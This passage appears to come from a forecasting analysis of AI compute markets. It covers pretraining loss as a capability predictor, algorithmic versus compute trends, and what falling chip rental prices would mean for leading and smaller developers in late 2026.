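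Pretraining loss can explain why capabilities move differently from hardware trends, although it doesn't measure hardware. Kaplan says developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The acceleration that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found justifies assuming a faster algorithmic trend only if training compute did not also rise much.

A fall in chip rents can help or hurt the leading developers, depending on its cause. If rents fall because new data centres have opened, the leaders can train larger models for the same money. If rents fall because customers want less AI, the leaders may soon have less money to spend. Smaller developers benefit in both cases. Capital spending helps to identify the cause, since companies that expect weak demand will order fewer chips.

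In late 2026, The Information reported a surplus of chips, but rental indexes were still high in early December. Until those indexes fall for several months or large companies cut their investment plans, continued spending growth and high computing prices are a better short-term assumption than a return to steadily falling prices.
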